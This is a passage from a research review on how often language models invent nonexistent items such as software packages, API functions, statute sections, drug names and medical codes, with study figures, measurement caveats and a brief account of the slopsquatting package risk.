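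Leong and Linzen changed the training text to find out what the models had learned from. They deleted all but 18 of the 1,146 passive sentences that used the verb *drop*, so that its active uses outnumbered its passive ones by about 180 to 1, as they do for *last*. They made 12 such changes, pairing four ordinary verbs with three that resist the passive, and trained five new models for each. The altered verb always became less acceptable in the passive, by 2 to 4 points of log probability, while other verbs showed no significant change. But it became as unacceptable in the passive as the verb it was paired with in only one of the 12 cases. Frequency was therefore only part of the evidence the models used, and further experiments showed that a verb's meaning also mattered.

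These results support entrenchment but do not test whether competing expressions have a special role. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* that they do. They compared pairs such as *donated the books to the library* and *donated the library the books*, and measured how much more surprising the second was. The frequency of the competing form predicted this gap much better (partial correlation of 0.72) than the verb's overall frequency did (0.24). When they trained GPT-2 further on text with three times as many of the usual forms, the gap grew by 0.73 bits per word.

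Wang and colleagues object to using the gap as a measure. More examples of *donated the books to the library* make that sentence more probable, which widens the gap even if the probability of the wrong sentence stays the same. Their own experiment therefore measured only the probability of the wrong sentence. They trained small models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For a given verb, they removed every sentence like *Tom made me laugh* from one copy of the text and equally many other uses of the verb from another. If models used preemption, removing the competing sentences should have made *Tom laughed me* more likely, but it became less likely for most of the six verbs.

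The researchers attribute this to verbs such as *boil*, which occur in both patterns (*she boiled the water*, *she got the water to boil*). They argue that models learn from these verbs that the patterns go together, so an example of one counts in favour of the other. When the researchers removed competing sentences for many verbs at once, a weak effect in the direction of preemption did appear for most of the six verbs. This happened whether they removed all 7,452 competing sentences or only the 4,675 with verbs that, like *laugh*, normally take no object. Results for single verbs rest on few examples. The text has only 15 competing sentences for *smile*, and the effect for that verb changed direction when the researchers split words into tokens differently.

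Most of these findings are consistent if models learn exceptions one word at a time. Leong and Linzen's ordinary verbs were common, and none was as rare as *defenestrate*. Bonial and colleagues invented their words, so a model had no earlier uses to learn from and could avoid them only by applying a restriction from their class. The remaining conflict is over preemption. Wang and colleagues have the better measure of it, although they tested only small models and one kind of sentence.

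Most entries in a package registry are rare, like the verb *defenestrate*, rather than common, like *drop*. A model may learn from many examples that a famous package has no separate module for some purpose, but it will rarely have enough evidence to learn this about an obscure package. And if package names behave like the verbs that Wang and colleagues studied, seeing `@ember/test-helpers` raises the probability that the model assigns to `@ember/service`.

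### Extending a pattern by analogy

How strongly existing items support an invented one depends on how a model generalises. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, an older model with public training data. They invented 50 adjectives, such as *cormasive*, for each of four endings and checked whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun in *-ity* (*cormasivity*) or the one in *-ness* (*cormasiveness*). They compared its choices with those of two simpler programs that learned from the same text. One derives rules and applies the most reliable one that fits, while the other stores all the examples and chooses the ending whose examples most resemble the new word.

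For adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, which nearly always take the same noun ending, the rule-based and analogical programs matched GPT-J equally well (89.3% of the time for *-able* and 99.7% for *-ish*). For less regular adjectives, the analogical program that counted every occurrence of a word matched GPT-J best. It gave the same answer for 68.8% of adjectives in *-ive* and 70.3% of those in *-ous*, compared with 66.2% and 65.7% for the best rule-based versions. The difference for *-ive* was not statistically significant.

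For the invented adjective *pepulative*, GPT-J preferred the noun *pepulativeness*, by analogy with *manipulativeness*. Most similar adjectives take *-ity*, but *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training data and *manipulativity* only 26 times. GPT-J was also more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones, even where the pattern has almost no exceptions, as with adjectives ending in *-less*. Hofmann and colleagues take this as evidence against rules, which should treat all such words alike. It shows that GPT-J stores information about individual words, but a model could do that and also have a general rule.

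People seem to count each word once, however common it is. When 22 English speakers judged the same invented words, the analogical program matched their choices best when it also counted each word once. GPT-J agreed with the speakers on 63.2% of adjectives in *-ive* and 50.3% of those in *-ous*. The much larger GPT-4 agreed with them less often, on 44% and 40%.

A model that generalises package names in this way would give most weight to names that resemble very common packages, even if those packages are atypical. A missing name has no stored examples of its own to count against it, so how likely it seems to the model depends on similar names.

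### Probability as a test of membership

If models gave every member a higher probability than every non-member, a simple cutoff would separate them. Researchers have tested this by pairing real words with invented ones and counting how often a model gives the real word the higher probability. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022), in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, trained small networks on about 9 million words, and the real word scored higher in more than 90% of pairs. The figure was still about 80% for real words that were not in the training text. The training text gave no evidence that these words existed, so their higher probabilities must have come from their form.

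Real words do tend to be more wordlike than invented ones. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, examined a later test built with a similar method. In 70.3% of its pairs, the real word had the more typical sequences of three sounds. They therefore made a new test with 4,129 pairs. In about half of them the two words were similarly wordlike, and in the other 2,000 the invented word was the more wordlike one. They trained models on ordinary spelling and on three kinds of phonetic transcription:

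| Type of pair | Accuracy after 10 million words | Accuracy after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Similarly wordlike, real word is one token | 93–99% | 98–99% |
| Similarly wordlike, real word is several tokens | 77–82% | 80–81% |
| Invented word is more wordlike | 48–51% | 40–50% |

Guessing would give 50%. A model that judged only by sound patterns would get nearly all the pairs in the last row wrong, so the models had learned something about which words exist, but the effect of wordlikeness cancelled it out. With more training text, the models trained on spelling stayed at chance, and those trained on transcriptions fell below it. The extra text may not have caused this decline, because the models trained on it were also about 12 times as large, and Ku and Pierrehumbert trained each model only once.

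These models are tiny by current standards, but larger ones have a comparable problem with sentences. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The hardest comparison was between an impossible event involving a related word (a brake gives a car a parking ticket) and an unlikely one involving an unrelated word (an explorer gives a car a parking ticket). The models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models were often worse.

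The probability a model gives an item also depends heavily on how common the item is. Hofmann and colleagues found that, across 19,320 English words, frequency explained 75% of the variation in GPT-J's log probabilities but only 37% of the variation in how familiar people found the words. A rare word like *precancellation* seems familiar to people because they recognise its parts.

A low probability can mean that a name is rare, that it has an unusual form or that it is not on the list. A cutoff strict enough to exclude `@ember/service` would probably also exclude many real but obscure packages.

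## How often do models name software packages and functions that do not exist?

Software gives the cleanest measurements of false acceptance because a program can look up every package name a model writes in the registry and get a definite yes or no. Researchers can therefore check millions of names without judging any by hand. The harder parts are deciding which words in an answer are package names and which date's version of the registry to compare them with.

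### Rates in the models of 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Code doesn't always show which packages it needs, so the researchers mostly got the names by asking the model that wrote it. They compared these names with complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

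Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not on the lists. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The rate was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

Some of the invented names recurred consistently, while others were accidents of sampling. When the researchers repeated 500 questions that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions and 39% in none. Limiting the models to more probable tokens didn't lower the error rate, which would make sense if the invented name is often the most probable one.

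Few of the invented Python names were near-misspellings. Only 13.4% were within two single-character changes of a real name, and almost half needed at least six. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so the models had picked a name from the wrong list. Just 0.17% were packages that PyPI had since deleted.

Spracklen and colleagues also gave four of the models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. CodeLlama called most names valid, but the other three models were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. This gap between recognizing invented names and avoiding them resembles the one that Bonial and colleagues found between classifying invented adjectives and using them.

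### Rates in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows the share of package mentions that were inventions and, in the last column, the share of answers with at least one:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
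| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

All five rates per mention lie between the rate of the best commercial model of 2024 and that year's commercial average. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer an outlier. The similar figures don't prove that commercial models stopped improving, because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, whereas the earlier study mostly asked models to list packages, and a model may list packages it would not use in code. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates.

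Small open models still name nonexistent packages far more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages in four programming languages. The share of names that did not exist ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

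Every model Churilov tested produced nonexistent names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. He suggests that Python's naming conventions are more varied, so there are more ways to combine familiar parts into a name that doesn't exist. Among the small models, three had a higher rate in Python, four had a higher rate in JavaScript, and Llama 3.1 8B had the same rate in both.

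The type of question affects the rate of invented packages more than the programming language does. In Churilov's data, 4.8 to 5.4% of package mentions were invented when the questions were written from package descriptions, about twice the rate for questions from Stack Overflow (2.3 to 3.1%). Rates were also higher for questions about topics and packages popular in 2023 than for those about older ones, even though 2023 was long before these models were trained. Rarity probably explains this better than the training cutoff does, because people have written less about newer packages.

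The rate can fall to zero on routine tasks. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, collected 1,134 Python programs from six models, using a standard set of tasks that rely mostly on well-known libraries. None of the programs imported a package that did not exist. When the researchers asked for programs that used obscure or made-up libraries, often naming the libraries in the prompt, 244 of 600 programs imported a non-existent package. An average such as 4% is therefore a poor guide to what a particular programmer will see.

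### What counts as an invented package

Python programmers install an image library as `Pillow` but import it as `PIL`, so a researcher who looks up every imported name on PyPI will count some correct programs as errors. This was the largest of several corrections that Churilov made to his own earlier figures in November 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

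| Reason for removal | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| import name of a real package | 189 |
| package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| uncertain, or a spelling variant of a real name | 12 |

All five models' rates fell by about a fifth. The 51 mentions in the second row came from checking answers against outdated lists. Across all models, 161 different names earlier listed as invented belonged to packages that had existed all along. Using only a current list would have caused the opposite error, counting as real the 25 invented names that people registered later. For a few names, Churilov could not tell whether the package had existed at the time of the answer, because the registry had removed it along with its creation date.

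Churilov's method probably still counts some real Python packages as invented when their import names differ from their package names, because the table that matches the two covers about 1,157 common cases and misses rarer ones. JavaScript programs normally import a package under its own name, so these errors raise only the Python rate and may explain part of the difference between the two languages.

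Modules that come with a programming language can also be miscounted as inventions. Python includes `math` and `json`, so neither needs to be on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that counting such modules as inventions raised one Python rate from 19.0% to 28.4%. None of the names Churilov counted were such modules.

Import names also cast doubt on a result from Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*. They gave 300 requests for Python code to two Llama models that programmers can run on their own computers. Their detector flagged 179 of 823 package names as inventions, but 90 of these flags were for names already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe those packages as low-quality lookalikes of well-known ones, some perhaps registered to catch mistakes. But 36 of the 90 flags were for `PIL`, the name programs use to import Pillow. Somebody has registered `PIL` on PyPI, and the detector checks its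 table of import names only when PyPI has no entry, to stop attackers from exploiting the table. It would therefore flag a program that correctly imports Pillow. Counting five other well-known libraries with the same problem, 54 of the 90 flags may be false alarms.

### Why models invent the same names

All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but about 42% of the times a model wrote an invented name. In the 2024 test, by contrast, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models.

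Churilov offers two explanations. Models learn from much the same public text, so if tutorials call a package by an informal name or its import name, every model can learn the wrong name. Models may also overextend naming conventions, as with `@ember/service`. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the real package `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http` alongside the non-existent `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`. The second name follows the pattern of the first, and only the project that owns the `@opentelemetry` prefix could register it.

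Packages for the programming language Go have web addresses as names, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reports that more than half of the GitHub addresses that small coding models wrote did not exist. The models had learned that Go packages are usually on GitHub, but they often made up the rest of the address.

The form of the 104 shared names fits both explanations, since a tutorial writer's slip and a model's mistaken analogy could both produce a name that differs from a real one by one character. Of these names, 54 are one character change away from a registered name, and 81 are within two changes. They are much closer to real names than the typical invented name in 2024, although the registries have grown since then, which makes close matches more likely.

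Comparing pairs of models gives mixed evidence on whether shared text is the main cause. If it were, two models from one company should make especially similar errors, assuming they trained on similar data. Yet of all the names that Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented, only 17.6% came from both. The highest overlap was 34.2%, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Raj and Sahu found more agreement between their two Llama models. When the smaller one kept failing, they gave the request to the larger one, which failed in 71 of 85 cases and often produced the same names. But these were the hardest requests, and they did not try a second model from another family.

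Overlap between models is also hard to interpret when each model answers each question only once. In the 2024 test, 39% of invented names never reappeared when the same model answered the same question again. Two runs of one model would therefore overlap only partly, and a comparison between models needs that overlap as its baseline.

Researchers could get better evidence from a model with public training data. They could search the data for each invented name, remove the documents that contain it and retrain the model, much as Leong and Linzen did with passive sentences. If the model still invented the name, it would have to be extending a pattern. Researchers could also show several models a few real members of a package family released after training ended, and see which others the models made up. If the models made up the same ones, the cause could not be a shared mistake in their training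 data. The cause matters because correcting tutorials would do little about names that models form by analogy.

### The risk of installing an invented package

Security researchers call it *slopsquatting* when an attacker registers a package name that models tend to invent. Names that a model reliably repeats are the most useful to an attacker, particularly if models from several companies invent them. But attackers can't register all of these names, because PyPI prohibits some and only Ember's developers can publish under `@ember/`.

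So far there is little sign of attackers using the method widely. Churilov's list of 104 shared inventions was accidentally public for about six months, and in that time somebody registered one of the names, for an empty package. Unpublished names were also registered at a rate of about 1%, although a test of this size could detect only a large effect of publication. One unpublished name became a malicious package. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

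Looking up a package name that a model invented protects a programmer only while nobody has registered that name. Once someone has, the lookup can't show whether the package is safe or is the one the programmer needs.

### Functions that do not exist

A model can also choose a real package but call a function that the package does not have. Each version of a package offers a fixed set of functions to other programs, called its *application programming interface* (API), so this too is a closed list. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a test built from 622 short Python programs that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each program stops just before a function call, and a comment describes what the call should do. The researchers checked whether the model's call had the right function name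 and an acceptable set of arguments (the inputs a function takes).

They also counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, made valid calls 93.7% of the time for functions with more than 100 occurrences, but only 38.6% of the time for those with ten or fewer. For the 11 other models, 4.5 to 34.8% of calls to these rare functions were valid, although all reached at least 79% on frequent ones.

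Jain and colleagues describe three kinds of error behind invalid calls: calling a function that does not exist, calling the right function incorrectly, and calling a real function that does something else. They do not give a separate rate for each, but in another experiment they flagged every call by GPT-4o to a non-existent function, along with calls in which the model gave part of the name a low probability. For rare functions, they flagged 50.6% of calls, so at most that share were calls to non-existent functions. At least 11 of the 61 percentage points of invalid calls were therefore errors of another kind.

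Documentation helped greatly when it always described the right function. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, made valid calls in 41.8% of all tasks without help, 52.7% when the researchers supplied the function's name, and 86.8% when they also supplied its list of arguments. Much of the model's difficulty was therefore with the arguments, which are a short closed list for each function.

Search tools do not always find the right page, so the researchers also tested documentation that was about the right function only half the time. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's calls were valid:

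| | Rare functions | Medium | Frequent functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.6% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 66.4% |
| Documentation for every call | 47.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 51.5% |
| Documentation only when a check fails | 55.4% | 82.0% | 94.2% | 74.6% |

Supplying documentation for every call helped GPT-4o with rare functions but did much more harm with frequent ones, where it lost 39 percentage points, because the wrong page often led it away from a call it would otherwise have got right. Four other models lost 18 to 26 points on frequent functions. For StarCoder2-3B, documentation stopped hurting results on frequent functions only when the search found the right page more than 80% of the time.

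The last row of the table shows a more selective method. The model first writes a call without help, and a program looks up the function in an index of all Amazon and Microsoft functions. The program supplies documentation only if the function is missing from the index or the model gave some part of the name a probability below 0.8. For GPT-4o, it supplied documentation for 3.4% of frequent functions and 50.6% of rare ones. The lookup catches invented functions, and the probability threshold can also catch calls to real but wrong ones.

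These results describe models from 2024, and newer work on functions has mostly examined what kinds of errors models make, not how often they make them. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) removed function names and arguments from real Python and Java code and had three coding assistants fill them in. They manually classified 3,209 errors in function names and 3,492 in arguments. Invented functions and arguments were one of the two most persistent problems. The other was choosing a function that exists but does not suit the task, so looking up its name cannot reveal the error.

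## How often do models invent laws, drug names and official codes?

A programmer who tries to install a non-existent package gets an error message within seconds. A lawyer who cites a non-existent case or a patient who asks about a non-existent drug gets no such warning, so the mistake lasts until somebody looks the item up. Error rates in law and medicine are also harder to interpret than those for packages, because many studies in these fields use "hallucination" both for items that don't exist and for false statements about items that do.

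### Why false citations are easy to write

Most laws number their sections in sequence, so a citation to a missing section, such as section 1052 of Title 18, looks ordinary. Gaps can arise when legislatures repeal sections without renumbering the rest or when drafters reserve numbers for later use. Legislatures also insert new sections between old ones. Thailand's Social Security Act has a section 77 quater, but a reader can't tell from that number whether a section 77 quinquies exists.

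A wrong section number usually still matches a real section. In a hypothetical act with sections 1 to 200, six of them repealed, a model that picks a number at random from that range would cite a missing section only 3% of the time. Otherwise it would cite a real section, nearly always an irrelevant one, and checking that the section exists would not reveal the error.

Citations to court decisions have more parts. In *United States v. Farris, 171 F.4th 920*, 171 is the volume of the Federal Reporter and 920 is the page where the decision begins. A model can easily combine plausible party names with a volume and page where a different case begins, or where no case begins.

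### Invented laws and real ones misused

The most recent figures are for Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from decided court cases, at first from memory alone. It checked the statute sections the models cited against a collection of 106,041 sections, and excluded citations that the collection could neither confirm nor rule out.

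Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Its successor, Fable 5.2, invented one of the 4,940 it cited, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model from Nvidia, invented 53% of the sections it cited. Extra legal training lowered GLM 5.3 Flash's rate only a little, from 14.9% to 11.1%.

Gaps in the numbering explain few of these errors. Of the 19,815 invented citations, 82% were to laws that do not exist, and 18% were to nonexistent sections of real laws. Most of the invented laws came from two Nemotron models, so the split may differ for other models.

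Models that invent nothing can still cite the wrong law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each model's citations with the court's, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Answering from memory, 12 of the 13 proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60, and the legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.12. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since a model may cite relevant sections that the court did not need.

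*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) counts the two kinds of error separately. An automated judge classified 5,140 citations from 15 models:

| | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
| Real law that does not support the claim | 45.2% |
| Non-existent law | 1.6% |

Only about one in 29 wrong citations was invented. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% of its citations correct, while Amazon's Nova Lite had the highest invention rate, at 5.8%. Three legal experts agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. Their check didn't separate wrong citations from invented ones, so it supports the 53.2% figure better than the 1.6% figure. Invention may be rarer than in the Thai test partly because the Colombian count covers only numbered laws, and a wrong number often belongs to another real law. Thai acts have names, which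 a weak model can make up freely.

### Older figures for court cases

Many papers still cite two older results that measure a broader class of errors than invented citations. In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). They counted false statements about real cases as hallucinations. In 2025 Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering, and found hallucination rates of 17 to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes this as the rate of false citations. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) more accurately refers to unsupported claims, which include real cases cited for something they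 do not establish.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* mainly shows that the reported rate of invented citations depends on how complete the checking list is. If the list lacks a real case, a correct citation to that case is counted as invented. Churilov's corrected package counts showed the same problem, but complete lists are much harder to obtain for court decisions than for packages.

Newer models have not always cited cases more accurately. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 had a significantly higher share of hallucinated citations than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The newer models cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate judged 34.7% of the laws and precedents in answers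 by OpenAI's o3 to be false, compared with 11.7% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the Thai results suggest that the best models have since almost stopped inventing statutes, but they do not show whether the same is true of court decisions.

### Inventions that reach the courts

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited many cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since collected similar cases from around the world. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The material is usually a fake citation but can be another kind of invented argument. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s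 Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

The database had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

Delays in recording cases may explain part of it. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin must have added many of the older cases later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too. Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate without knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants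 write with AI.

### How drug names invite invention

Unlike section numbers, drug names contain parts with set meanings, called stems. The ending *-tinib* marks drugs that block enzymes called tyrosine kinases, such as imatinib, and *-mab* marks monoclonal antibodies, such as rituximab. WHO assigns the stems internationally. In the United States, a council co-sponsored by the American Medical Association adopts drug names and coordinates them with WHO. The beginning of a name usually has no meaning, so it is easy to invent a name like *doltanserin* by putting a made-up beginning before a real stem.

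Existing names on the list can also be a misleading guide to which names WHO would add. Since 2021, WHO has given new antibodies endings such as *-tug* and *-bart* instead of *-mab*. A new name ending in *-mab* would resemble those of many existing drugs, but WHO would no longer approve it.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how models respond to invented drug names. For 653 drugs on an AMA list of stems, they kept the stem and replaced the beginning of the name, for example turning *ampicillin* into *dimicillin*. They searched Google to make sure that no drug had the new name. They asked ten models questions such as whether dimicillin is effective for a bacterial infection, and a language model judged whether each answer treated the drug as real.

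The results for three small open models add up to these totals:

| Model | Treated real drugs as real | Treated invented drugs as real | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74% | 36% | 38 points |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 55% | 39% | 16 points |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 71% | 15 points |

Meditron3 is a version of the Qwen model with further medical training. It recognised more real drugs than Qwen, but it accepted almost twice as many invented ones, so its selectivity was less than half as high. A test with only real drugs would have shown the improvement but missed the increase in false acceptances.

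Models were less likely to treat words without a stem, such as *dimiglimto*, as real drugs, so the ending contributed to the errors. Models even treated *tablecillin* as a medicine, although it begins with a familiar word. A multiple-choice version offered "non-existent drug" as an answer, but larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini models chose the definition that matched the stem more often than the small models did. Better recall of what stems mean may therefore increase this error.

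The answers rarely showed that the model had inferred a drug's purpose from its name. When Mo and colleagues asked for explanations of 70 invented names, Qwen chose the matching definition for 41 but mentioned the name's ending in only eight of those cases. When Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invented drug in an open-ended answer, it expressed no uncertainty 98% of the time.

In a sample of 70 answers that accepted an invented drug, 79% included information about real drugs. Models often presented the invented name as another name for a real drug and gave it that drug's properties. Models can also make false statements about obscure members of a list in the same way. For example, OLMo credited seliciclib, a real drug, with clinical trials of other drugs ending in *-ciclib*.

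### Invented diseases, tests and species

Even a name without a drug stem can seem real in a medical setting. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can pick out fabricated medicines. Mo and colleagues cite it as showing that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for drugs.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested a wider range of made-up medical details in 2025. They wrote 300 clinical queries, each containing one such detail, such as a blood test for "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign". Six chatbots elaborated on the false detail in 50 to 82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. One answer described the invented Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea. The queries presented the details as fact, so these rates partly measure how readily models go along with what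 a user tells them. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the errors considerably.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented two-part names for microbial species and allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, 33.6% of the answers treated the species as real. The rate was 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 0.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Because these figures cover only invented species, they do not show whether GPT-5-nano was better at recognising them or would also answer "NA" more often for real species.

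### Medical codes

Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures as codes from official lists. In 2024 Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested four models on more than 27,000 codes from a year of care at New York's Mount Sinai hospitals. The models received each code's official description and had to supply the code. GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code for only 45.9% of diagnoses in the older ICD-9-CM system and 33.9% in its replacement, ICD-10-CM, according to Healthcare IT News' *LLMs are not ready to automate clinical coding, says Mount Sinai study*.

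Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, show how many wrong codes do not exist. They used hospital discharge summaries and SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each clinical concept a number. When the researchers marked the phrases that needed codes, three models answered as follows:

| Model | Correct | Real but wrong | Not in the US edition |
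|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

Between a fifth and a third of the wrong answers were codes missing from the US edition. A few of these are real codes from other organisations' editions, such as the one from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers work for a company that sells coding software, which they used to label much of the test data. A reasonable code that differs from the software's choice counts as wrong, so this probably makes the models look less accurate than they are, but the labelling does not affect whether a code is in the catalogue.

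If each distinct code is counted once, the share missing from SNOMED rises to between 34 and 53%, because real codes recur throughout the summaries while most invented ones appear only once or a few times. Another 4 to 5% of the distinct codes were real but SNOMED had retired them.

Almost all the missing codes broke SNOMED's format rules, so they are ill-formed items rather than plausible non-members, in the terms used for package names. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a *check digit*, which software calculates from the other digits to detect typing errors. In most of the experiments, the check digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes, whereas a random digit would be right about a tenth of the time. The models may therefore have often written a real code with one digit changed or two swapped, the errors that check digits are designed to catch. GPT-5.2 also took some codes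 from LOINC, a separate list of laboratory tests.

A person reading the record would not notice a wrong check digit, but a short program could use it to reject nearly all these codes without consulting the catalogue. Package names can't be screened this way because they have no check digit.

### Regularity, rarity and lookup

The stem in a drug's name lets a model infer what an unfamiliar name should mean, which makes invented drugs convincing. The digits of a SNOMED code do not describe the concept, so a model has to memorise the whole code and may write an unassigned number if it remembers only part of it. Section numbers in a law also have to be memorised, but they have so few gaps that a wrong number usually belongs to a real section.

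The evidence on rarity is mixed. Mo and colleagues counted how often their 653 real drug names appear in OLMo's training data. About 19% appear fewer than 100 times, including 37 names that never appear. Another 37% appear at least 10,000 times. OLMo relied somewhat more on the whole name when the name appeared more often, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.19).

Born and colleagues found almost no relationship between how common a concept is and how often models invent a code for it (a correlation of −0.04). With cloud functions, by contrast, models made far more errors on rare ones. But Born and colleagues measured frequency in hospital notes, which may be a poor guide to how often the codes appear in training data. Some of the phrases that produced the most invented codes were standard blood-test abbreviations such as *MCV* and *RDW*, which appear constantly in notes, usually with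 a test result and no SNOMED code. None of the legal studies gives comparable figures for how often individual sections or cases occur in training text.

All these domains have lists that a program could consult, although some are harder to use. WHO publishes its drug names, SNOMED requires a licence, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking US court cases, as Hicks describes. For statutes, the program also needs the right date. Of 156,650 Thai court decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, 51% cite law that has since been amended or repealed.

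When models choose from search results, they rarely invent codes. In Born and colleagues' test of this method, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each produced one non-existent code, and GPT-5.2 produced none. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) found that most of the 33 models it tested on a different list almost stopped producing invalid codes. Models still had difficulty choosing the right code in the SNOMED test, and some models in the Thai test never used their search tool.

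The rates cannot show whether models are worse at law, drugs or codes. The legal and coding studies mostly count items that models wrote, while the drug study counts how often models accepted a made-up name they were given. The models also differ in age and size. The Thai test includes some of the strongest models of late 2026, but the full acceptance rates for drugs come from models with about 7 billion parameters. A fair comparison would give the same models the same kind of test in each domain, with real and invented items of similar rarity.

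## Does the error rate depend on how the question is put?

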